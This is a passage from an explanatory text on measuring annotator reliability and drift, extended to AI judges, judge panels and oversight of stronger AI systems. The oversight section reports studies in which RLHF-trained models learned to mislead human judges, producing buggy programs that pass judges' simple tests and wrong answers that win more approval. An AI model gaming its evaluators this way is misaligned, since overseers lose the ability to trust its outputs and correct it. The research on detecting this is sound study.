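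With few expert-labelled items, counting correct labels is a poor substitute for comparing logarithmic scores. In the running example, a static model and a dynamic model that followed B's change correctly would give different final labels on only about 8 of the 60 expert-labelled items. The dynamic model would be right on about five of these and the static model on about three, a difference that could easily be luck. The logarithmic scores use all 60 items, because they also depend on how much probability each model gives the correct label. The dynamic model's score would be higher by about 4.6 on average, with a standard deviation of 2.8. Real models have to estimate the annotators' accuracies, so the lead would usually be smaller.

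A reasonable rule is to use the static model unless the dynamic one leads by at least 3 in total. A lead of 3 means that the expert's answers are about 20 times as probable under the dynamic model as under the static one. If the static model were correct, a lead that large would occur at most about 5% of the time. With the figures above, the dynamic model would reach this lead in roughly seven out of ten projects like the running example. If the lead falls just short of 3 but agreement has clearly changed, a good compromise is to fit separate static models to the labels from before and after the change.

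The scores for each period can change the decision:

- If the dynamic model leads overall but does clearly worse in one period, its drift variance may be too high, or it may be blurring a sudden change. The analyst should try a lower drift variance or a change point.
- If both models are confident but often wrong in the same period, the annotators may share a mistake, such as a misread guideline, which neither model can correct.
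- If most annotators have given only a handful of labels, the static model is the better default, because their records are too short to show drift.

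## When the annotators are labelling rules or AI models

The reliability of labelling rules and AI models can change, sometimes suddenly, even though they do not tire. They can label a million items overnight, but they often make the same mistakes as one another.

### From rules to training labels

Weak supervision means training a model on labels combined from inexpensive, error-prone sources. For example, an engineer who wants a spam filter but has no labelled messages might write a rule that flags the words "free money", add an older classifier built for another mailbox, and prompt a language model to classify the messages. Each source votes on a message or abstains. A label model estimates the sources' accuracies from their votes and gives every message a probability of being spam. The engineer then trains an ordinary classifier on those probabilities. This classifier can use features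 that none of the rules use, so it can also label messages on which every source abstained.

The label model solves the same problem as Dawid-Skene. Mazzetto and colleagues point out that the two are equivalent if the sources' errors are independent given the true label and all items come from one unchanging distribution. In practice, a crowd project may have hundreds of annotators with a few labels each, while a weak-supervision project typically has a handful of sources and tens of thousands of items. Having so many items makes the estimates of each source's accuracy precise, but one pair of sources with correlated errors can distort all of them.

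Mazzetto and colleagues' method requires a vote from every source, so they replace each abstention with a random label. This is simple but wastes information. If a source votes on 40% of items and is right 90% of the time, random filling lowers its apparent accuracy to 66%. Its votes then get a log-odds weight of 0.66 instead of 2.20.

A better option is to treat "abstain" as one more label in the confusion matrix. Suppose the "free money" rule votes spam on 40% of spam messages and 4% of others, and otherwise abstains. A vote then multiplies the odds of spam by 10, while an abstention multiplies them by 0.60/0.96, or about 0.63, so it is weak evidence that the message is not spam.

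### Accuracy from three-way agreement

With three sources, an analyst can work out accuracies directly from agreement rates, without EM. The calculation is the one that recovered annotator B's average accuracy earlier. For two sources with accuracies p₁ and p₂ and independent errors, twice the agreement rate minus 1 is

C₁₂ = (2p₁ − 1)(2p₂ − 1)

Three sources provide three such equations for three unknowns. Suppose three rules vote on all of 10,000 messages, with accuracies that never change:

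| Pair | Agreement rate | C |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 67.5% | 0.35 |
| 1 and 3 | 60.5% | 0.21 |
| 2 and 3 | 57.5% | 0.15 |

For rule 1, the three values give:

p₁ = ½ × [1 + √(C₁₂ × C₁₃ / C₂₃)] = ½ × [1 + √0.49] = 85%

The same steps give 75% for rule 2 and 65% for rule 3. The formula requires rules that are better than chance. It also assumes that each rule is equally accurate on both classes, which is rarely true of rules that look for signs of only one class.

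Dividing by a small number magnifies noise. If chance lowered the agreement between rules 2 and 3 by one point, the estimate for rule 1 would rise to nearly 88%. With more than three sources, Mazzetto and colleagues therefore divide by the largest C among the other sources.

Correlated errors do much more damage. Suppose rules 2 and 3 look for overlapping keywords and agree on 67.5% of messages instead of 57.5%, with their accuracies unchanged. The formula now estimates accuracies of 73% for rule 1, 88% for rule 2 and 73% for rule 3. Rule 2 therefore narrowly outweighs the other two together, so the final labels always match rule 2's and are 75% accurate, compared with 85% for rule 1 alone.

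### Why a fixed rule can drift

A rule's accuracy can change even if its code doesn't, because accuracy also depends on the items. Mazzetto and colleagues give the example of a detector that labels animals with tails as cats and those without as dogs. If half the animals are cats, all cats have tails and 10% of dogs don't, it is right 55% of the time. If tailless breeds such as bulldogs become more popular and make up 40% of the dogs, its accuracy rises to 70%.

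Their adaptive window, which keeps doubling in length until agreement changes, suits this situation. At each step it compares the C values from the last r items with those from the last 2r. If nothing has changed, the two sets should differ only by sampling noise, which shrinks in proportion to 1/√r. With three sources and the settings from their experiments, the window stops growing when any C value differs by more than about 3.6/√r. An older half that differs from the newer half moves the combined average only half as far, so the change in agreement has to be fairly large:

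| Items in the newer half | Smallest change in agreement that stops the window |
|---|---|
| 256 | 22 points |
| 1,024 | 11 points |
| 4,096 | 5.6 points |
| 16,384 | 2.8 points |

The method comes with a guarantee. At any given moment, with a probability the analyst chooses, the largest error in the estimated accuracies is at most

constant / τ² × the smallest value, over all windows r, of [noise from r items + total change in accuracy over those items]

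where τ is the margin by which every source beats chance. In other words, the method does about as well as someone who knew the drift in advance and picked the best window, apart from the constant. Earlier methods needed the analyst to specify a maximum rate of change. However, if the weakest source is 60% accurate, 1/τ² alone is 100, so the formula shows how the error shrinks with more data but is no use as a margin of error. It also requires at least three sources with independent errors. For more than two classes, Mazzetto and colleagues mention running a separate yes/no problem for each class, but the answers may contradict one another and the guarantee no longer applies.

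AI judges, which are language models that grade other systems' output, have the same weakness as fixed rules. *PromptOps* (2026) describes how an unchanged judge can come to agree less with people because users, policies or the mix of cases have changed. Re-scoring a fixed set of old items cannot detect this, because those items don't reflect the changes.

Detecting a change in an AI judge's reliability takes new expert labels on current items. *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (2026) describes a company that had people label about 300 items each week, favouring newly added ones. The judge stayed within the range of human disagreement every week of a large online trial, so the company never had to adjust it. This suggests there was no large change, but if a judge matches people on 90% of items, comparing two random samples of 300 will reliably detect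 only a fall of about eight percentage points or more.

### New versions and new prompts

Replacing a model with a newer version can change an annotator completely overnight. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, had old and new versions of three open models score the same research proposals:

| Change of version | Average score | Share of top 30% replaced | Pairs of proposals tied |
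|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 to 3.6 | 0.33 standard deviations higher | 37% | 18% |
| Gemma 3 to 4 | 0.11 lower, possibly by chance | 39% | 26% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 to 3.2 | 0.45 higher | 59% | 86% |

The new Mistral version gave 93% of proposals the same score. It still wrote specific comments on each proposal, and when asked to list defects, it found more in flawed proposals than in clean ones. Rewording the prompt restored some of the spread in its scores, and on code reviews the same version could still distinguish good work from bad. Its reliability therefore depended on the model, prompt and task together.

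Zhang and Yang distinguish three ways a model's scores can change when a new version replaces the old one. If all scores move up or down together, as when an annotator's threshold shifts, the project can recalibrate them. If the order of the items changes, the project has to score the old items again with the new version. If most items get the same score, the labels carry almost no information and the project shouldn't use the new version. Zhang and Yang propose distinguishing these cases before the switch with an audit of about 200 model calls on reference items. The choice of reference items matters, because Gemma's new version looked 0.30 standard deviations stricter on their specially chosen set but only 0.11 stricter on ordinary proposals.

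A new prompt can have similar effects. In *Who Drifted*, Li made a judge's prompt stricter, which made the product under test appear to get worse. The monitoring system attributed the apparent decline to the judge if the judge's scores on fixed, human-labelled items triggered an alarm before the product alarm or within 300 items after it. This attribution was correct in 110 of 120 runs on one dataset and all 240 on another.

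One big advantage of AI annotators over people is that a new version can relabel all the old items. If that costs too much, the analyst can treat each combination of model and prompt as a separate annotator with its own confusion matrix. Neither remedy helps when the items themselves have changed.

### Two language models and 400 human labels

Al Mujahid, Chatterjee and Imran (2026), in *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories*, used a Dawid-Skene model with only two annotators. They collected 35,278 comments, dated December 2022 to March 2026, in which programmers mentioned using AI. Two language models labelled each comment by the type of task and by how the AI had contributed. The two language models agreed on 67% of comments for task type and 57% for contribution.

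Without expert labels, little can be learned about the accuracy of two annotators. If they disagree on 33% of items, at least one of them must be wrong on at least 16.5% of items. If the task is yes/no, their errors are independent and balanced between the classes, and both beat chance, their agreement rate also gives a minimum accuracy for each. An agreement rate of 67.5% could come from accuracies of 85% and 75%, or equally from 100% and 67.5%.

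More classes don't solve the problem. The task question had seven possible labels, including "false positive" for comments that didn't really concern AI use. Pairs of labels provide 48 independent frequencies, but the model has 90 unknowns. EM can therefore stop at many different answers that fit the data equally well, and which one it reaches depends largely on where it starts.

Al Mujahid and colleagues set that starting point with 400 human-labelled comments and held back another 100 for testing. On the test comments, the combined labels' chance-corrected agreement with the human labels was 0.70 for task type and 0.81 for contribution, where 1 is perfect. Two human coders had scored 0.76 and 0.66 with each other before they resolved their disagreements. Overall, the combined labels were about as good as one person's.

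The smaller classes are less convincing:

| Share of comments with a clear task | Human coding | Combined labels |
|---|---|---|
| Improving existing code | 5.0% | 16.0% |
| Finding and fixing bugs | 6.5% | 1.5% |

The human-coded comments were a random sample within each programming language, so differences this large are very unlikely to be due to chance. (The published human counts add up to more than the stated total.) Al Mujahid and colleagues take the second row as evidence that developers seldom ask AI for help with bugs. Labelling errors are a more likely explanation, since the 400 comments would have included only about 20 on bugs. The correction for totals described earlier would have been a better use of the held-back labels.

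The study then measures trends over 40 months, assuming independent errors and one fixed confusion matrix per model. Its discussion of possible weaknesses mentions neither assumption. The share of comments about improving existing code rose by about 4.5 percentage points. But most comments were about writing new code, and if the models had become six percentage points more likely to mislabel those as improvements, the same trend would have appeared with no change in what programmers did. This could have happened even with fixed models, because the comments and the code around them changed. Only 8% of the comments date from before 2024, so the 400 human labels include only about 32 from that period, too few to check for such a change.

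### Panels of AI judges

Many projects combine the votes of several AI judges. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from 2024 and 2025 on four tasks. In three, the models judged the logical relation between short texts, and the majority answer of 100 people was the true label. In the fourth, RewardBench, they chose the better of two chatbot answers.

| Method | MNLI | SNLI | AlphaNLI | RewardBench |
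|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 72.0% | 77.7% | 88.7% | 92.7% |
| Dawid-Skene, no expert labels | 70.7% | 77.6% | 89.5% | 92.7% |
| Votes weighted by measured accuracy | 72.2% | 77.7% | 88.7% | 92.7% |
| Best single judge | 71.8% | 84.2% | 91.2% | 95.5% |
| Prediction if errors were independent | 94.0% | 91.7% | 96.3% | 99.5% |

Kohli expresses the overlap in the judges' errors as a number of effective votes:

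k / [1 + (k − 1) × average correlation between errors]

On MNLI, the average correlation between judges' errors was 0.39, so nine judges were equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be equivalent to only 1/0.39, or about 2.6. Choosing judges from different companies barely helped, because the three most correlated pairs each consisted of judges from different companies. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% if their errors had been independent.

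The weights in the third row came from about 800 labelled items, far more than most projects have, yet they added almost nothing. The judges' error rates on MNLI were all between 28% and 36%, too similar for weights to matter.

Expert labels helped much more when judges differed in quality. *Calibrate, Don't Curate* (Li, 2026, not the Li of *Who Drifted*) tested 38 judges on 350 pairs of answers, using the labels on half the pairs to measure the judges and the other half for evaluation. Majority vote was 70.4% accurate, and Dawid-Skene without expert labels was 70.9% accurate. Weighting the judges based on the first half raised accuracy to 73.9%, and keeping only the three judges that did best on that half raised it to 80.3%.

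Dawid-Skene's probabilities also had a log loss of 1.68 in that test, worse than the 0.69 from answering "50%" every time. With 38 overlapping judges, the probabilities were far too close to 0 or 1.

Li argues that projects should nevertheless keep all the judges and recalibrate the combined probability, and reports a log loss of 0.016 for this method. Each wrong answer has a log loss of at least 0.69, so the average can be 0.016 only if more than 97% of answers are right. That is hard to reconcile with 73.9% accuracy before recalibration, so the result needs checking before anyone relies on it.

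Dawid-Skene can also lose its advantage over a plain average when the evaluation set is small. *AGORA* (Ahn, 2026) compared methods for combining five judges' ratings, using human ratings only to check the results. On 1,600 news summaries, Dawid-Skene's scores had a rank correlation of 0.555 with human ratings, compared with 0.521 for a plain average. With only 50 summaries, the correlations were 0.529 and 0.526. On a five-point scale, Dawid-Skene needs 25 probabilities for each judge, and 50 items are too few to estimate them well. Ahn's own model uses only five numbers per judge and still reached 0.550 with 50 summaries.

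Other methods model the correlations between judges. Balasubramanian and colleagues add a term for each pair of judges, so that two matching votes can carry more or less weight than the sum of their separate weights. With six judges and no expert labels, this raised accuracy from 82% to 90% on relevance, from 72% to 79% on toxicity and from 61% to 68% on summaries, compared with weighted voting. Kohli concludes that better aggregation can't overcome correlated errors, but did not test a method like this one. The number of effective votes measures how much judges repeat one another, and does not limit how accurately a model of their joint behaviour can infer the correct labels.

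*CARE* (Zhao, Shin and colleagues, 2026) instead looks for shared causes of error, such as a common preference for long answers. It separates the judges' scores into several underlying factors and, by default, treats the one with the strongest influence across the judges as quality. That would be the wrong factor if length affected all the judges' scores more than quality did. A small set of human ratings can identify the right one. Zhao and colleagues report up to 26.8% fewer errors than existing methods, though in Ahn's comparison on the full set of news summaries their method did slightly worse than Dawid-Skene.

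These methods need more judges than many projects have. With six judges, Balasubramanian and colleagues' model has 43 unknowns, and the votes provide 63 independent frequencies. With three judges, it has 13 unknowns, but the votes provide only seven frequencies. A simpler option for a project with three AI judges and 60 expert labels is to measure how often the majority is right when all three agree, and when each judge in turn disagrees with the other two. That leaves an average of 15 expert labels per group, so the margins of error are around 20 percentage points, but the estimates remain valid however strongly the judges' errors are correlated.

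## When people or weaker models judge stronger AI systems

AI developers need labels for work that is hard to check, such as a long program or a research calculation. The annotators are usually people who have a few minutes per answer, or models weaker than the system under test, and the items are the system's answers. Verification by a specialist is slow and expensive, so only a few items have expert labels. Researchers use the term "scalable oversight" for the problem of supervising systems more capable than their supervisors.

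Judging a stronger AI system's answers is in many respects the same problem as labelling items. A judge who marks answers right or wrong has a confusion matrix, in which sensitivity is the share of right answers the judge approves and specificity is the share of wrong answers the judge rejects. If several judges mark the same answers, Dawid-Skene can combine their labels, as it can for any panel of AI judges.

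The comparison with ordinary annotation fails because the labels can change later items. Dentists' readings of an X-ray don't change the tooth, but developers train AI systems on their judges' labels, so later answers come to suit the judges. The expert may also be less reliable than the system on the hardest questions.

### A steady judge and a stronger system

A judge's accuracy can fall because the answers have changed, even if the judge hasn't. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, used 15 language models both to solve problems and to check one another's solutions. On mathematics, the model Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong solutions from a weak model, Llama-3.1-8B, but only 17% of those from the stronger Qwen3-32B. The weaker model's errors were often easy to spot, such as contradictions within a solution. The stronger model tended to make a mistake early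 and then reason consistently from it.

Whether the checking models approved a correct answer depended more on the problem. They often worked out their own answer and rejected anything different, so on hard problems they rejected correct solutions when their own answers were wrong. Using a stronger checker didn't help much with strong solvers, because GPT-4o and a far smaller model both missed most of those solvers' errors.

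People have the same difficulty. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained small language models to win approval, then asked people to judge answers from before and after training. The judges had three minutes for each question about a long text and ten minutes for each program, and they didn't know which version had produced an answer.

| Task and training signal | Judges' error rate before | After |
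|---|---|---|
| Questions, signal specific to the task | 42.9% | 58.5% |
| Questions, general preference signal | 40.8% | 48.2% |
| Programming | 31.3% | 45.7% |

The share of correct answers hardly changed. On questions that both versions got wrong, the judges' approval rate rose from 41.0% to 65.1% with the task-specific signal. More time might have helped the judges, but the comparison shows that the same kind of judge under the same conditions can do much worse on a new version's answers.

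### Why old expert labels overstate accuracy

Suppose a judge approves 95% of right answers from any system, but rejects 68% of an old system's wrong answers and 17% of a new system's wrong answers. The old system is right 50% of the time and the new one 80%.

| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's overall accuracy | 81.5% | 79.4% |
| Answers the judge approves | 63.5% | 92.6% |
| Approved answers that are right | 75% | 82% |

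The judge's overall accuracy barely changes, although approving everything would now be slightly more accurate. An analyst who relied on expert labels for the old system's answers would expect 92% of the approved new answers to be right. Using the old error rates to correct the new approval rate would give

(92.6% − 32%) / (95% − 32%) = 96%

as the share of new answers that are right, when the true figure is 80%. The expert labels were correct, but they measured how well the judge handled a different system's mistakes. A project should therefore treat each combination of judge and system version as a separate annotator and collect new expert labels on the current system's answers.

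Landesberg and Narayan (2025), in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, turn this into a routine test. They use expert labels to learn what quality each judge score implies, then check on a small expert-labelled sample from every new system whether the average difference between expert label and predicted quality is still zero. With GPT-5 as the expert, the predictions passed this test for three variants of a chatbot but failed it for a deliberately unhelpful one, overestimating its quality by 0.31. That was an extreme case, and a small sample could easily miss a moderate change.

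Random expert checks also become less informative about missed errors as systems improve. Sixty checks of a system that is right 80% of the time include about twelve wrong answers, enough to measure the judges' 17% rejection rate on them only to within about 21 percentage points. If the system is right 98% of the time, the checks include about one wrong answer. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) points out that adding judges doesn't solve this without further assumptions, such as that three judges make independent errors. Random checks need valid expert labels but not a correct model of the judges.

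### Rater reliability in preference data

Many training labels for language models come from raters who compare two answers and pick the better one. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers use these choices to fit a reward model, which predicts what raters will prefer, and then train the language model to score well on it.

Reward models usually rely on the Bradley-Terry model, which gives every answer a score r. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a survey of its statistics, describes versions that add a reliability β for each rater:

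probability that rater k prefers answer 1 = 1 / (1 + e^(−βₖ(r₁ − r₂)))

If answer 1 scores one point higher than answer 2, a rater with β = 1 prefers answer 1 73% of the time, one with β = 0.5 prefers it 62% of the time, and one with β = 0 picks at random. A rater with a negative β tends to choose the worse answer. *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (2026) notes that reversing the sign of every score and every β leaves all the probabilities unchanged. This is the label-switching problem again, and a few trusted comparisons can resolve it.

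In this model, unlike in a confusion matrix, raters are more likely to make errors when two answers are close in quality. A rater with β = 1 picks the better answer 88% of the time when the gap is 2 points and 62% when it is 0.5. If a new system's answers are all similarly good, raters will agree less even though none of them has changed. A project can show some of the same pairs in every collection round to tell whether the raters or the answers have changed.

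The raters often differ between rounds. Jha (2026), in *Whose Gold?*, analysed a dataset in which two crowd workers and two screened experts judged each pair of answers. On the 2,885 pairs where the two raters within each group agreed, the groups gave different labels 23.6% of the time and picked opposite winners 9.2% of the time. A project that switched from one group to the other could mistake this difference for drift. The experts disagreed with each other on about half of all pairs, so a single expert's preference is a poor reference label.

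Small changes to the instructions can matter just as much. Jha asked an AI judge for the same ratings in a different output format, and it repeated its earlier choice on only 47.2% of 500 pairs. It switched from the first answer to the second on 146 pairs, and from the second to the first on only three.

Individual raters are also inconsistent. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated 75 comparisons after three days and favoured the same answer in 68.0% of them. Agreement was 73.9% when they had first called one answer much better and 58.6% when they had called it slightly better. Inconsistency alone doesn't show drift, but *Measuring Preferred Representation in AI-generated Images with Community Scorers* (2026) describes a possible case of it. One annotator rated some images again after six months and agreed only moderately with their earlier ratings (a weighted kappa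 of 0.54). They seemed to have become more critical of errors in how the images represented people.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, argue that stressful working conditions could shift many raters' preferences in the same direction. Adding raters who work under the same conditions would not remove this shift. No data yet support this hypothesis, and public datasets seldom record enough about working conditions to test it.

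### Students that outperform their supervisors

A model trained on weak labels doesn't necessarily inherit all their errors. In 2023, Burns and colleagues found that strong models trained on weaker models' labels often outperformed the weaker models, an effect they called weak-to-strong generalization. According to *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026), a GPT-4-level model trained on labels from a GPT-2-level model recovered a substantial part of the performance gap between them.

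What a student model learns depends on how its supervisor's errors are distributed. Suppose there are five equally common kinds of question, and a yes/no supervisor is 80% accurate overall. If its errors are random within each kind, a student that learns one simple rule per kind can average them out and get everything right. If the supervisor is always wrong on one kind and always right on the other four, the same student learns the wrong rule for that kind and is also 80% accurate. A student that memorises every label copies the errors in both cases.

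Later theory makes this more precise. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* (2025) summarises one result as

student's error ≤ supervisor's error − (misfit − ε)

where misfit measures how far the student's predictions differ from the supervisor's labels. A student that reproduces every label has zero misfit, so the formula promises no improvement. But disagreement is only useful if the remainder ε is small, and the formula does not show how to achieve that. Other explanations depend on the student having greater capacity, stronger restrictions on what it can fit, or training that stops before it absorbs the supervisor's errors.

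Recent methods try to keep strong models from simply copying weaker ones. *Weak-to-Strong On-Policy Distillation* (2026) argues that direct imitation of weaker models limits a strong student and damages its existing abilities. It instead trains the student on the difference between a better and a worse weak model. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) emphasizes checking whether the strong model can already answer a question before relying on a weak label.

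For a labelling project, the kind of error therefore matters as much as the error rate. A student model trained on the labels is likely to copy errors that are concentrated in one type of item. Sorting the expert-checked items by type can show whether errors are concentrated in this way or scattered.

### When to hand a case to a person

The system from Mou and colleagues decides, case by case, whether to use a classifier's answer or a person's, based partly on the person's recent record. Its network has one output for each class and another for handing the case over. For each training case, it minimises

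−ln(output for the true class) − [1 if the person was right, otherwise 0] × ln(output for handing over)

The average loss is smallest when the outputs are proportional to the classifier's and the person's chances of being right. If the classifier is 85% sure, the system should hand the case to a person who is currently 95% accurate, but not to one who is 70% accurate.

The main test used photographs and simulated people whose accuracy followed the curves of three real crowd workers from CIFAR-10H, chosen because they had drifted. The table shows how often the combined system was right:

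| System | Worker 1 | Worker 2 | Worker 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores time | 90.4% | 91.5% | 93.9% |
| Separate setting for each position in the session | 93.8% | 93.5% | 94.9% |
| Uses the record of recent correctness | 93.7% | 93.7% | 94.8% |
| Same network with the record withheld | 93.3% | 93.6% | 94.8% |

Almost all the improvement came from learning when in a session each person usually got worse. The record itself added at most 0.36 points. It helped more when a simulated person's accuracy unexpectedly dropped by 15 points for five photographs, adding 0.2 to 0.6 points. Late results did more harm than wrong ones. For the first worker, the record's contribution fell to 0.15 points when results arrived only every ten photographs, compared with 0.27 when 30% of results were wrong.

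Mou and colleagues also replayed the workers' real answers and found gains of 3.8, 1.8 and 0.8 points, the last of which could be due to chance. The replay shows that the system can handle real answers, which depend partly on the photograph. However, the accuracy curves used in training came from these same answers, so the replay does not show that a pattern from one session predicts the next.

The other tests relied more heavily on simulation. On chest X-rays, the average AUC rose from 0.792 to 0.836 with one pattern of drift and from 0.774 to 0.806 with another. Mou and colleagues took these patterns from a study of trainee radiologists' reports but exaggerated the drift, because at a realistic size it was too small to affect the decisions. On hate speech, with invented accuracy curves, the gains were about 0.9 to 1.4 points.

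The system also needs someone to verify the person's answers later. That is possible when a biopsy eventually settles a diagnosis, but not when nobody can check the answer. The method also assumes that the task stays the same. If the person were judging a stronger AI system's work, a new version of that system could lower their accuracy at once, but the drop would appear in their record only after their answers were verified.

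### Training on the judges' mistakes

Training a system on aggregated labels rewards it for matching those labels, even where they are wrong. In the programming test, Wen and colleagues noticed that human judges typically checked a program with two or three simple tests, so they rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests available. This reward correlated with human judgments (0.59) almost as well as one person's judgments did with another's (0.63). After training, the share of programs that people approved rose by 14.3 percentage points, although hardly any more were correct. The model had learned to write programs that passed the judges' tests but still contained errors and were harder to read.

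Expert labels collected before training can easily miss this problem. If 1% of a system's answers are wrong but persuasive enough to convince every judge, a random sample of 60 answers has a 55% chance of containing none of them. If training then makes such answers much more common, an aggregation model fitted to the old labels will still treat unanimous approval as strong evidence that an answer is right. The project therefore needs fresh expert checks during training, including checks of answers that every judge approved.

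Adding AI judges to a panel of crowd workers may strengthen the crowd's blind spot instead of correcting it. All three AI judges in Jha's study agreed more with the crowd workers than with the experts, by 3.7 to 6.9 percentage points. The cause is unknown, but adding such judges would give the crowd's preferences even more weight.

### When the expert is wrong

Expert errors matter more as systems improve. Suppose an expert is right on 95% of questions and a system on 98%, their errors are independent, and the answers are numerical, so two wrong answers rarely match. The expert and the system disagree on about 6.9% of questions, including 4.9% where the system is right and the expert is wrong. About seven in ten of the system's answers that the expert marks wrong are therefore correct.

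In *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) found errors of this kind in practice. They collected 50 unpublished research problems in theoretical physics from leading specialists. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 49, but the researchers at first marked several of those answers wrong. After consulting the specialists, they found subtle errors in the original solutions. In each case, Astra's answer matched the corrected solution.

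A larger audit suggests that faulty answer keys are common. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) had physicists review questions from six standard tests. On the three tests drawn from public sources, they examined 152 questions that GPT-5.6 Sol had apparently failed on every attempt. They traced 148 of the failures to errors in the questions, reference answers or grading, and four to the model.

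Rechecking only the answers marked wrong can raise a system's score but never lower it. If the expert and the system make the same mistake, the answer is marked right and nobody rechecks it. An audit should therefore also recheck a random sample of answers marked right. The earlier correction for expert error doesn't solve this, because it requires the expert's errors to be independent of the system's and the expert's accuracy to be known.

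### Other ways to get trusted labels

Some answers come with a proof that a machine can check. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) gives the example of deciding whether any combination of true and false values satisfies a logical formula. If the system supplies such a combination, a simple program can confirm it without an expert's answer key. Comparing an answer with a key is less reliable, because the key or the comparison may be wrong. In Ansari and colleagues' audit, one grading program gave no credit for P/(3√6) because the key gave the same quantity as √6P/18. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) points out that many tasks have no precise definition of success, so people still have to judge them.

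Decomposition splits a hard question into easier ones and combines the answers. It can produce a trusted label only if the parts are very reliable. If a conclusion depends on ten answers, each with an independent 95% chance of being right, all ten are right only about 60% of the time.

In debate, two AI systems argue for opposing answers in front of a judge. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) found that debate raised human judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while hearing a single adviser did not improve it. Results for weaker AI judges were mixed, and in some settings their accuracy fell. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites earlier experiments in which debate worked better than other forms of oversight, though all of them became less successful as the supervised system grew stronger. Human judges were still wrong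 about 42% of the time after a debate, so the project needs expert labels to measure their reliability.
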